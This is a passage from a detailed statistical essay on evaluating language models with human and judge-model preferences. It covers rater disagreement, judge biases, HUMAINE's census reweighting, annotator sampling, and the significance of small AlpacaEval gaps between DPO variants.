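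The size of the gap did not help identify the pairs that divided raters. Between a strongly divided pair and one on which raters agreed, the divided pair had the smaller gap 40 to 49 per cent of the time, slightly less often than expected by chance. Training on every individual verdict instead of the majority label did not help.

A standard reward model gives each answer a single score, so even a perfect one would predict a 50 per cent chance of either answer being preferred, whether annotators were evenly split or the answers were equally good. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models that predict the spread of opinion about each answer as well as the average. The best one distinguished pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on 62 per cent of the time on MultiPref and 65 per cent on HelpSteer2. It predicted individual preferences on MultiPref as accurately as the standard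 model, at 66 per cent. Its detection of disagreement is an improvement, but a filter based on it would still miss many divided pairs.

### What judge models do with refusals and questions

A judge model using the instructions from Arena-Hard, an automated benchmark, picked a winner on 74 per cent of the MultiPref pairs that divided people and 73 per cent of those they agreed on. On HelpSteer2 the rates were 57 and 65 per cent. Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would declare a tie on divided pairs. But if three of four people prefer A, a judge that picks A matches most of them, and a tie would hide that people care about the difference.

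The judge also preferred some kinds of answer to others, which could favour one alignment method over another. On divided pairs where one answer complied with a request and the other refused, the complying answer won 68 per cent of the time and lost 18 per cent. When both answers were refusals, those that suggested professional help won 77 per cent of the time, while those that simply said the model could not comply won 22 per cent. In a separate test on ambiguous requests, answers that covered several interpretations scored an average of 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for those that asked for clarification.

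Zhang and colleagues then used a reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of about 1,000 real user requests. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying answer every time. On six others, a model asked for clarification, and the judge preferred a different answer on five. Six cases are too few to establish a bias against clarifying questions, but one of the refusals shows that a refusal can be penalized unfairly. In that case, a user linked to a picture of an integral. The judge gave 8 to an answer that thanked the user for the image and began solving it, and 3 to one that said the model could not view images and asked the user to type out the expression.

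If a model refuses on those 21 prompts and loses them all, its win rate is about one percentage point lower than if each had counted as a tie, which is enough to reverse a close comparison. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. This would stop the penalty but also remove many of the prompts on which a cautious method and a compliant one behave differently. Reporting results on those prompts separately would still show these differences.

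### Disagreement as error

The original HelpSteer2 team (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) treated most disagreement as noise. Three people scored each answer, and two more joined them if the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points. The team kept only the three sets of scores that agreed most, and later dropped pairs on which large differences remained. In all, the team and its contractor discarded about half of the annotations. Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791. Zhang and colleagues restored the discarded annotations for their analysis.

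Some of that rise came from clearer instructions, but discarding dissenting ratings raises kappa whether or not they were wrong. With only two possible verdicts, at least three of any five raters will agree, so keeping the three most in agreement would produce perfect agreement even if all five tossed coins. In the example of X and Y, this rule would remove the one rater who strongly preferred Y. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some differences reflect individual preferences. A reward model trained on their filtered data picked the designated better answer on 92 per cent of RewardBench, a leading score in June 2024. This result supports filtering where one answer is accepted as better, but it can't show that the discarded preferences were mistakes.

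A gentler approach keeps every rater and estimates how reliable each one is. Crowd-BT, a model that Chen, Bennett and colleagues introduced in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (2013), gives each rater a probability η of agreeing with the "true" preference. For strengths a and b,

P(rater prefers A) = η × a/(a + b) + (1 − η) × b/(a + b)

When η is 1, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. When η is 0.5, the rater votes at random, so the votes have no effect on the ranking. When η is 0, the model reverses each of the rater's votes, on the assumption that the rater is malicious or has misunderstood the task.

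Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, apply a similar idea to chatbot ratings. They multiply the gap between two models' ratings by a number for each rater, θ:

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(A's rating − B's rating)))

A large θ means the rater reliably prefers the higher-rated model, and a negative θ means the rater tends to prefer the lower-rated one. Liu and colleagues propose warning or excluding raters with a negative θ.

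Liu and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena votes from 2023. Estimating θ takes many votes per person, so they kept only raters with at least 50. That left 42 people and 4,321 votes, out of 33,000 votes from about 13,000 network addresses. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.758 for predicting votes, compared with 0.750 when all raters counted equally. The reported uncertainty was about 0.007 on each figure, so the gain is small at best. The method did much better in simulations. When the researchers randomised or reversed some raters' votes, it identified those raters with about 90 per cent accuracy and kept the ranking much more stable. But the simulations did not include honest raters with unusual tastes.

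Both methods can reverse the votes of an honest minority. Suppose seven of ten raters always prefer A's detailed answers and three always prefer B's short ones. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit gives A a win rate of 70 per cent, a lead of 147 Elo points. Crowd-BT can fit the votes perfectly by setting η to 1 for the seven and 0 for the three, which turns every vote for B into a vote for A. A's fitted win rate then approaches 100 per cent, limited only by a term that keeps the strengths finite. In am-ELO, negative values of θ for the three raters have the same effect.

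By contrast, *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) treats differences between annotators' labels as information to keep. It argues for the word "variation" over "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that two views can't both hold. It also assumes that annotators usually give their best judgment, an assumption an evaluator can check.

### Showing the same rater the same pair again

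If raters share one preference on each pair and differ only through random errors, someone who judges a pair twice should agree with their own first verdict no more often than with another rater's. Stable differences in taste will make raters agree with themselves more often than with each other.

In Zhao and colleagues' study of paintings, each expert judged 30 pairs twice and gave the same verdict on 78 to 93 per cent of them. All five experts in a group agreed on 42.4 per cent of pairs and at least four agreed on 65.6 per cent, which implies that any two agreed on between 63 and 70 per cent. Random slips can't easily explain why experts agreed less with each other than with themselves. Even if every expert were as inconsistent as the least consistent one, slips alone would leave all five in agreement on at least 52 per cent of pairs. Some experts may have remembered their earlier verdicts,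 though, since as few as ten other pairs came between the two showings.

People may be less consistent about chatbot answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared answers to their own queries, written with and without personal information about them, and judged some of the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 cases (68 per cent). The rate was 74 per cent for answers they had first called much better and 59 per cent for slightly better ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Each person judged different pairs, so agreement between people can't be measured. In the DPO summarisation test, two volunteers agreed 65 per cent of the time. The tasks differ, but if people agree with themselves only slightly more often than with each other, much of the disagreement between raters could come from individuals changing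 their judgments.

Some ratings seem to reflect no preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a rater who scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. It makes little sense to keep such scores as information about human values.

Removing inconsistent raters can still change the result. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters gave scores 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm label on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Random answers pull scores towards the middle of the scale, which could explain part of the gap if most of the content was harmful. Retesting also can't detect when raters interpret the same word differently. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative"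 and one who takes it to mean "supportive" will both give consistent verdicts, but they are answering different questions.

A retest needs fewer verdicts than a full evaluation. If people agree with themselves 80 per cent of the time and with each other 65 per cent of the time, about 135 repeated verdicts and another 135 from different people would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Clustering by rater would raise the number needed somewhat.

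## HUMAINE: raters as a sample of a population

If people have stable but different tastes, a win rate depends on who the raters are. Chatbot Arena counts the votes of whoever visits the site, and the DPO summarisation test used 25 volunteers from around Stanford. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) instead recruited people by age, ethnicity and politics, then weighted the results to match the census. Their evaluation, HUMAINE, ranked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first of 28 models.

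All three researchers work for Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for studies like this one, so their employer gains if readers conclude that representative samples matter. They have released the data, so others can check the results.

### The participants and their verdicts

Petrova and colleagues report 23,404 participants from the US and UK, in 22 groups. The groups are three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. They overlap because each participant has an age, an ethnicity and usually a political affiliation. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

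Participants chose their own topics and sent each message to two anonymous models at once. They could judge a conversation only after at least three turns, and the median conversation lasted six. They then answered five questions, choosing one of the models or a tie each time. Four questions covered task performance and reasoning; communication style; how smoothly the model adapted to the conversation; and trust, ethics and safety. The fifth was which model won overall.

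The 119,890 verdicts come from about 23,980 comparisons, roughly one per participant, so clustering by rater should matter little. There may be fewer than 23,404 distinct people, because Prolific let people take part once for each group they belonged to. An early abstract of *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* gives 21,352 participants, which is also the number of completed comparisons in *HUMAINE* (2025), Prolific's blog post about the project. But even if each person completed three comparisons, with a correlation of 0.1 between the same person's verdicts, the design effect would be only 1.2 and the intervals about 10 per cent too narrow.

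### Adjustments for each group

Petrova and colleagues start from Davidson's version of Bradley-Terry, which has room for ties, and fit a separate tie parameter for each of the five questions. Each language model has a general strength, plus adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. For a given participant, A's advantage over B is

(A's general strength − B's general strength) + (A's adjustments − B's adjustments)/√3

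A model's "adjustments" are the sum of its three numbers for that participant's groups. Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of three characteristics on the same scale as the effect of one. The odds that A wins a decisive verdict are e raised to the power of twice A's advantage. If A and B have equal general strength, but the adjustments for people over 55 are +0.1 for A and −0.1 for B, A's advantage among those people is 0.115. A then wins 56 per cent of their decisive verdicts.

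With 28 models and 22 groups, each question needs 616 adjustments, each based on only about 130 to 190 verdicts. A win rate from so few verdicts has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so many apparent differences between groups would be noise.

Partial pooling reduces this noise by pulling each group's estimate towards the average, with a stronger pull on groups that have less data. In a simple version, the weight on the group's own result is

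weight = (spread between groups)² / ((spread between groups)² + (standard error)²)

Suppose a model wins 50 per cent of verdicts overall, and its true win rates in different groups have a standard deviation of 4 points. In one group it wins 60 per cent of 50 verdicts, with a standard error of 6.9 points. The weight on the group's own win rate is 16/(16 + 48) = 0.25, so the pooled estimate is 52.5 per cent. With the same win rate over 1,000 verdicts, the weight would be 0.87 and the estimate 58.7 per cent.

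Petrova and colleagues estimate the spread of the adjustments from the data, separately for age, ethnicity and politics. If age groups consistently prefer different models, the estimated spread for age is large and the age adjustments shrink less. Under their starting assumption, a typical adjustment would move a model from 50 to about 52 per cent of decisive verdicts, so large adjustments need strong evidence.

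### How reweighting can change the winner

The last step weights each group's adjustments by its share of the census population. An invented example with two groups shows how much the weighting can matter.

| | Share of sample | Share of population | Verdicts won by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 75% | 30% | 60% |
| Older people | 25% | 70% | 42% |

In the sample, A's win rate is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 42 = 55.5 per cent. In the population it is 0.30 × 60 + 0.70 × 42 = 47.4 per cent, so B leads. A leads only if younger people make up more than 44 per cent of the total.

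Reweighting also reduces precision, because it relies heavily on the group with the fewest verdicts. With 1,000 verdicts, the unweighted interval runs from 52 to 59 per cent, which looks like a clear win for A. The reweighted interval runs from 43 to 52 per cent. The evaluator could no longer say that A is better, but would need more older participants to say that B is.

Prolific says on its research site that the leaderboard "reflects the population rather than the sample". That is true only if, within each group, people who take paid online studies have the same preferences as people who don't. For instance, older people on Prolific may be more comfortable with computers than other people their age. Giving them more weight would correct the age balance but not that difference.

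The statistical model also adds the effects of age, ethnicity and politics together, with no terms for particular combinations. Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption using tie rates. Combinations of two characteristics accounted for 7 to 50 per cent of the variation in tie rates, and the largest effect was 8.5 points, for a combination of politics and ethnicity in the UK. One such combination had only 26 observations, which gives a standard error of about 6 points. More importantly, tie rates measure how decisive people are, not which models they prefer, so the check leaves open whether, for example, older Conservatives prefer different models from those their age and politics would separately predict.

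### First place and the places below it

HUMAINE scores each model by its expected points from one match against each of the other 27, with half a point for a tie. For overall winner, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6 per cent probability of having the highest score. DeepSeek's chat-v3-0324 was second, with a lead over the models below it. The intervals of the next few models overlapped closely, and many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable.

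Age changed the ranking most. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. For scale, two unrelated rankings of 28 models would differ by an average of 9.3 places. Mistral's magistral-medium-2506 ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among older people in both countries, so a sample of young Americans could have produced a different winner.

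Some of those 2.8 places are due to chance, since neighbouring models often have nearly equal scores. The groups are of similar size, so chance alone should move ranks by similar amounts on all three characteristics, and the figure of 1.3 for ethnicity suggests that this amount is small. Partial pooling complicates the comparison because it shrinks estimates less for a characteristic with a larger estimated spread, which leaves more noise in along with the real differences.

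Petrova and colleagues write in one passage that Gemini ranks first on all five individual questions, but in another that DeepSeek leads on one of them, communication style.

### What a 95.6 per cent probability means

A posterior probability is the probability of a claim given the data, the statistical model and its starting assumptions. Petrova and colleagues generated many possible sets of strengths, with sets that were more plausible given the data appearing proportionally more often. Gemini came first in 95.6 per cent of those sets.

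The posterior probability that Gemini is better than all 27 rivals is 95.6 per cent. A confidence interval does not give this probability, because it describes how a method performs over repeated samples. However, a posterior probability of 95.6 per cent is not equivalent to a significant result at the 5 per cent level. If all the doubt concerned one rival, Gemini's lead over that rival would be 1.7 standard errors, and an ordinary 95 per cent interval for the lead would include zero. Gemini would then come out ahead in a second study of the same size only about 89 per cent of the time.

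The probability also does not measure the size of the lead. VentureBeat reported that Gemini 3 Pro's "trust score" had surged to 69 per cent from its predecessor's 16. Those figures appear to be probabilities of ranking first on trust, ethics and safety. If a model has one close rival, its probability rises from 16 to 69 per cent when its lead changes by about 1.5 standard errors. That is roughly 1.5 percentage points of win rate for a question with 65 per cent ties and about 1,850 comparisons per model, the number of comparisons that BGR's *These 7 AI Chatbots Are Better Than ChatGPT, According To Users* gives for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

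VentureBeat also wrote that users had become five times more likely to choose the model in blind comparisons. That can't be true of the overall verdict, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was already winning far more than a fifth of its comparisons.

### Why two in three trust verdicts were ties

Ties made up 10 per cent of participants' overall verdicts but 65 per cent of their verdicts on the question of trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that models may have become similarly safe, or that ordinary conversations are a poor way to judge safety. Prolific's blog post adds that the question may not have applied to many conversations.

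The conversation topics make this last explanation plausible. GPT-4.1 classified 71.5 per cent of the conversations as requests for information, and sports and cooking were among the most common subjects. Two models can give equally trustworthy cooking advice and still differ greatly in how they respond to someone in crisis. The form had no "not applicable" option, so participants who saw nothing relevant to trust would probably have chosen a tie.

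If that explains most of the ties, the leaderboard understates real differences. Suppose 60 per cent of conversations never test trust and always end in a tie. In the other 40 per cent, model A wins 55 per cent of verdicts, ties 12.5 per cent and loses 32.5 per cent. The total tie rate is 65 per cent. With ties counted as half-wins, A's win rate is 61 per cent in the conversations that test trust but only 54.5 per cent overall.

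Participants may also have been unable to tell the difference. About 13 per cent of conversations concerned health, where a false statement can look as convincing as a true one to someone who doesn't know the answer. A tie would then hide an important difference. Collecting more verdicts of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between these explanations. Petrova and colleagues recommend conversations designed to raise sensitive or high-stakes issues. An evaluator could also add a "not applicable" button, or plant a known error in one answer and see how many participants still call a tie.

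With so many ties, it is uncertain even which model ranks first on trust. In Prolific's first results, which covered 27 models, Grok 3 was narrowly ahead. Petrova and colleagues added one more model and about 2,600 comparisons, and ranked Gemini first.

### Three annotators and eight systems

HUMAINE can support claims about a population because it has thousands of raters. Many evaluations have three or four raters, and the usual tests treat them as if they were the whole population.

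Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, re-examined one of their own evaluations, in which eight language models summarised the emotion of sentences in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers rated every model's emojis for 290 sentences on a scale of 1 to 5, giving 6,960 ratings. Gemma 3 27B had the highest average rating.

Sadab and Sakhawat used an F statistic to test whether the systems differed. F divides the variation between the systems' average scores by a measure of noise, and would be around 1 if the systems were equally good. They calculated it with two measures of noise and got opposite results.

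| | Annotators as the whole population | Annotators as a sample |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of noise | Variation left over between individual ratings | Annotators' disagreement about which systems are better |
| Calculation | 11.85 / 0.64 | 11.85 / 20.25 |
| F | 18.6 | 0.59 |
| p-value | Below 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.76 |
| Pairs of systems that differ significantly | 19 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

The left-hand column treats the annotators as a fixed effect and shows that these three people would probably give similar average scores if they rated another 290 sentences. The right-hand column treats them as a random effect and shows that the result gives no reason to expect other people to agree with them. A company whose three editors will approve every answer can use the first test, but anyone claiming that one model is better for Bangla speakers needs the second.

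The top-ranked model depended on which annotator was removed. Removing the first annotator put Claude 3 Haiku at the top, while removing the third put it last and Mistral Large first. Gemma stayed on top only when the second annotator was removed, although the paper's abstract states that the winner changes whichever annotator is left out.

The same thing can happen with pairwise verdicts. If three raters each judge 1,000 pairs and prefer A on 70, 62 and 39 per cent of them, A's average win rate is 57 per cent. Treating the raters as fixed gives an interval from 55 to 59 per cent, but treating them as a sample widens it to 17 to 97 per cent, because three raters provide little evidence about how much people in general differ.

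With three annotators, the second test could have detected a difference only if the systems' average scores had been more than twice as far apart, so a p-value of 0.76 does not show that the eight systems are equal.

Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that 27 annotators would make the ranking reliable, by the conventional standard that 80 per cent of the variation in average scores reflects real differences between systems. Twenty-seven is probably too few. When F is below 1, the standard estimate of the real variation between systems is zero, but their calculation appears to use the observed variation in average scores, which includes the annotators' disagreement. The study is good evidence that three annotators are not enough, but it doesn't establish how many are needed.

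Pairwise verdicts may suffer less from this problem than scores do, at least with judge models. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), nine judge models scored answers from 0 to 5. On MT-Bench questions, a single judge's reliability could not rise above 0.60, however many questions it scored. When judges chose between two answers instead, the limit was 0.986. That result comes from 11 systems and measures whether judge models agree with one another about which systems are better, not whether people would agree with them.

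### More prompts or more raters

A budget for 1,000 verdicts could pay for 1,000 prompts with one rater each or 50 prompts with 20 raters each. The number of distinct people also matters. It is easy to confuse with the number of raters per prompt, but an evaluator can collect one verdict per prompt and still use hundreds of people.

The table gives the margin of error for a win rate near 50 per cent without ties, assuming a correlation of 0.3 between verdicts on the same prompt and 0.05 between verdicts from the same person. The calculation adds the two design effects.

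| Prompts | Raters per prompt | Distinct people | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 7.6 points |
| 200 | 5 | 200 | 4.8 points |
| 200 | 5 | 5 | 10.8 points |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 8.0 points |

For an average win rate, the best design has as many prompts and as many people as possible. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves a similar result. When labels cost money and may contain errors, one label per item works best for comparing the accuracy of two classifiers.

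The answer changes if prompts are expensive. If writing a prompt costs as much as c verdicts, and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same prompt, the most precise design uses about

√(c × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

raters per prompt, provided that each verdict comes from a different person. With a correlation of 0.3 and prompts that cost as much as ten verdicts, that is about five. Repeated ratings therefore make more sense for tasks that experts spend days writing than for questions copied from a chat log.

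Evaluators also need more raters per prompt when they want to know how opinion divides on each prompt. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used data on toxic comments, chatbot safety and other subjects to simulate comparisons between a model that matched people's ratings and a slightly worse one. On the toxicity data, they needed 2,500 ratings, with one per comment, to detect the difference in how often each model matched the majority. They needed only 1,000, with 120 per comment, to detect the difference in how closely each model matched the full split of opinion.

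But 1,000 ratings at 120 per comment cover only about eight comments. That was enough in the simulation because it added the same proportion of noise to the worse model on every comment. Real models have strengths and weaknesses, and eight prompts could easily miss them. The preferred number of ratings per comment also depended on the statistic. For the split of opinion on toxic comments, 120 ratings per comment gave the lowest p-value, but five gave the narrowest confidence interval.

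In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of the research, Korn and Welty (2026) warn that one, three or five raters per item are often too few. That advice suits evaluators who want to measure the range of opinion, but for majority votes Korn and Welty favour more items instead.

Those simulations treated ratings of different items as independent, even though the same people rate many items. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), kept track of who gave each rating. In the toxicity data, the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch. Keeping those batches together raised the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. One rating per comment was still the best design for accuracy, but it required five times as many comments.

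Adding raters can make a ranking worse if the statistical model estimates something about each rater. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that spreading a small number of comparisons over more judge models left too few per judge and made the ranking noisier. With enough comparisons, more judges improved the ranking.

Sadab and Sakhawat recommend choosing between these designs with a small pilot in which several raters all judge the same prompts. The pilot shows how much of the variation comes from prompts and how much from people. It needs more than three raters, or the estimate of how people differ will be too uncertain to use.

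## AlpacaEval: length, prompts and half-point differences

Developers of new training methods can rarely pay for thousands of human raters. Since 2024, many have instead tested their DPO variants on AlpacaEval 2, which is cheap enough to run repeatedly because it uses 805 fixed prompts, one opponent and one judge model. Published gaps between methods are often a point or two, and sometimes half a point. With only 805 prompts, chance alone can easily produce gaps of that size.

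### Probabilities in place of verdicts

The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer 805 prompts. A judge model, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers to each prompt. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the evaluator records the probability that the judge assigns to preferring the tested model, rather than a win or a loss. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

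A probability of 0.5 counts as half a win, the same as a tie under the half-win rule, and other probabilities count in proportion. If the judge gives a model 0.55 on every prompt, its win rate is 55 per cent, whereas counting each preference as a full win would make it 100 per cent. Graded scores vary less than wins and losses with the same average, so the usual formula for a proportion gives an upper limit on their standard error.

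The probability measures the judge's confidence, not the share of people who would agree with its verdict. If a judge's graded scores are nearly always close to 0 or 1, they carry little more information than plain verdicts.

### Taking length out of the win rate

The original AlpacaEval randomised the order of the answers but did not correct for length, because human raters in its developers' data also tended to prefer longer answers. A model could therefore easily raise its score by writing more. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 64.3 per cent, compared with 22.9 per cent when they told it to be concise.

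Their correction estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been the same length. It uses a logistic regression:

log-odds of preferring the model = m + φ × tanh(L/s) + k × γ

Here m is the model's general advantage over the baseline, L is how much longer its answer is, and s is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts. φ is the effect of length on the judge's preference. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length matters less. In the last term, γ is the prompt's difficulty for the baseline, and k is how strongly the tested model's results depend on that difficulty.

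1. Estimate γ for each prompt from all the models on the leaderboard, then hold it fixed.
2. Fit m, φ and k for each model separately, so that adding a model does not change the older scores.
3. Set the length term to zero, calculate the preference on each prompt, and average the results.

Suppose that on one prompt m + kγ is −0.6 and φ is 0.5. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term adds 0.38, which raises the predicted preference from 35.4 to 44.5 per cent. Doubling the extra length would raise it only to 47 per cent. With the length term removed, GPT-4 Turbo's scores under the concise and detailed instructions were 41.9 and 51.6 per cent, much closer together than the uncorrected scores.

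The regression learns φ by comparing prompts where the model wrote relatively long answers with prompts where it wrote short ones. If a model's answers are longer when they contain more useful information, the regression attributes some of their quality to length. To show how someone could exploit this, Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to length and raised the win rate from 3.7 to 25.9 per cent. Adding a penalty that keeps φ small reduced it to 12.2 per cent.

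Length control also depends on how the evaluator measures differences in length. AlpacaEval's formula treats a difference of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) the same whether the answers have 20 and 40 tokens or 500 and 520. The style control that LMSYS added to Chatbot Arena's regression in 2024 divides the difference by the two answers' combined length, so the same 20 tokens count 17 times as much for the shorter pair.

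A more basic objection is that longer answers may contain more of what people want. Hu, Song and colleagues, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split the win rate into "desirability", which covers qualities independent of length, such as correctness, and "information mass", which depends on length. Setting the effect of length to zero removes credit for extra information as well as for padding. The adjusted win rate is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a training method does more than lengthen answers, but it may not match what users prefer.

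Dubois and colleagues' main evidence for the correction is that it raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement's p-value is 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The high correlation was also measured across models of very different quality, so it is weak evidence that AlpacaEval can rank variants of one model that are a point apart.

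### Two rankings from the same answers

In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) used AlpacaEval 2 to compare nine training methods on four starting models. Their own method, also called SimPO, is a variant of DPO that scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. CPO, an older method, uses the total log-probability and adds a supervised fine-tuning term. The table gives five of the results for Mistral 7B Instruct, along with scores on Arena-Hard, which has 500 technical prompts and does not correct for length.

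| Method | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 34.8% | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| CPO | 28.8% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| DPO | 24.9% | 26.8% | 16.3% |
| ORPO | 24.9% | 24.5% | 20.8% |
| R-DPO | 24.5% | 27.3% | 16.1% |

CPO beats DPO by 3.9 points on the raw win rate but loses by 3.0 points after length control. More prompts might not show which model is better, because both gaps could already be statistically significant. They would be significant at the 5 per cent level if the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.6 across prompts and the controlled rates were about as precise as the raw ones. Meng and colleagues report that CPO's answers were on average 50 per cent longer than SimPO's, and suggest that this helped CPO on Arena-Hard. Length control also cuts SimPO's lead over DPO from 9.9 points to 5.3.

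Meng and colleagues report standard deviations for AlpacaEval in an appendix and only the rates in the main table. For a rate near 25 per cent, the simple formula gives a standard error of about 1.5 points. Five of the nine methods have raw rates between 24.5 and 24.9 per cent on this model, and differences of at most 0.4 points are too small to rank them.

After length control, SimPO leads the best rival by 3.6 to 4.8 points on the four starting models. Each lead is only 1.5 to 2.1 standard errors if the scores are independent. Leading on all four models is stronger evidence, but all four tests used the same 805 prompts, so any prompts that happened to suit SimPO would have helped it each time.

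A little of SimPO's lead over DPO may come from more tuning. Meng and colleagues searched 12 combinations of SimPO's own settings and three values of DPO's, each with four learning rates. If they tried every combination and chose by AlpacaEval score, they picked SimPO's best result from 48 runs and DPO's from 12. If the settings made no real difference and scores had a correlation of 0.75 between runs, the larger search alone would give SimPO an advantage of about half a point.

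### Is 37.0 per cent higher than 36.5?

In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a tenth of the prompts in a preference dataset. They chose prompts with high "preference variance", meaning that a reward model strongly preferred some of the model's possible answers to others. The resulting model had a win rate of 37.0 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, which they call "significantly higher" than the 36.5 per cent reached by the best checkpoint of a model trained on the whole dataset.

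For a win rate of 37 per cent on 805 prompts, the simple standard error is

√(0.37 × 0.63/805) = 0.017

or 1.7 points, and for 36.5 per cent it is the same. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √2 times as large, or 2.4 points. The half-point gap is a fifth of that, and its 95 per cent interval runs from −4.2 to 5.2 points.

That interval is probably too wide, because both models answered the same prompts and faced the same baseline answers. A paired analysis uses the difference on each prompt. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the judge's preferences for models A and B on prompt i, then dᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ, and with d̄ as the average difference,

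SE = √(Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)))

This invented table, which uses whole verdicts to keep the arithmetic simple, shows how much difference pairing can make.

| | B beats the baseline | B loses to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| A beats the baseline | 250 prompts | 48 prompts |
| A loses to the baseline | 44 prompts | 463 prompts |

Model A beats the baseline on 298 of the 805 prompts (37.0 per cent) and model B on 294 (36.5 per cent). Only A wins on 48 prompts, only B wins on 44, and the two have the same result on the rest, so the standard error of the difference is about √92/805, or 1.2 points. Comparing the models prompt by prompt halves the standard error, but the 95 per cent interval still runs from −1.8 to 2.8 points.

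The same result follows from the correlation between the models' scores, ρ, which is 0.75 in this example:

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

For a half-point gap to be significant, ρ would have to be about 0.99. If the judge scored each prompt as a win or a loss, the gap could not be significant. Half a point is a net gain of four prompts, and even if the models differed on only those four, the sign test would give a p-value of 0.125. With graded preferences, the gap could be significant, but only if the judge scored the two models almost identically on nearly every prompt.

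A paired analysis requires both models' preferences on the 805 prompts, matched by prompt. Two averages are not enough, but anyone who has run the test already has the data. For length-controlled rates, an evaluator can repeatedly resample the prompts, refit both regressions and take the difference. If the correlation is about 0.75, an evaluator would need about 36,000 prompts for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of half a point.

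The length-controlled gap in the same table is larger, at 1.8 points (34.3 per cent against 32.5). If these rates are about as precise as the raw ones, the gap would be significant with a correlation above roughly 0.85 between the two models' scores. Two models trained from the same starting point could be that closely correlated, but the correlation can't be calculated from the published averages.

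Guo and colleagues have better evidence for their method from six other comparisons, in which they chose half the training prompts either by preference variance or by the largest gap in reward between two answers. Choosing by preference variance gave the higher win rate every time, by 1.0 to 2.0 points before length control and 0.4 to 2.1 points after it. All six comparisons used the same starting model and test prompts, but a consistent lead over six pairs of training runs is more convincing than a half-point lead in one.

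### What the 805 prompts represent

The standard error of 1.7 points treats the 805 prompts as a random sample from a larger population. Dubois and colleagues describe the prompts as relatively simple English instructions, meant to represent how people used the web demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot from Stanford. A result on AlpacaEval therefore generalises, at best, to other simple requests in English. The interval does not cover long documents, other languages or agents that use tools.

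Even on these 805 prompts alone, randomness in the models' answers and the judge's preferences can change a score by more than half a point. The Olmo 3 developers found a standard deviation of 1.24 points between runs of AlpacaEval 3. If AlpacaEval 2 varies as much, a model whose true score on these prompts is half a point higher than another's will still score lower in 39 per cent of comparisons that use one run of each model.

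Results on subsets of the prompts are even less reliable. Suppose A is truly 2 points better than B on every kind of prompt, and an evaluator splits the 805 prompts into five equal categories. With the variation in the example above, the difference within each category has a standard error of about 2.7 points, and B will lead in at least one category 72 per cent of the time. A developer could then report that B is better at writing, for example, although A is better at it.

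### Rewording the questions

The wording of a prompt is also partly arbitrary. In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) used GPT-5.2 to write four paraphrases of each of the 80 MT-Bench questions. For every wording, a judge model compared all 190 pairs among 20 language models. They ran the experiment with two judges, GPT-5 and the smaller, open M-Prometheus-14B.

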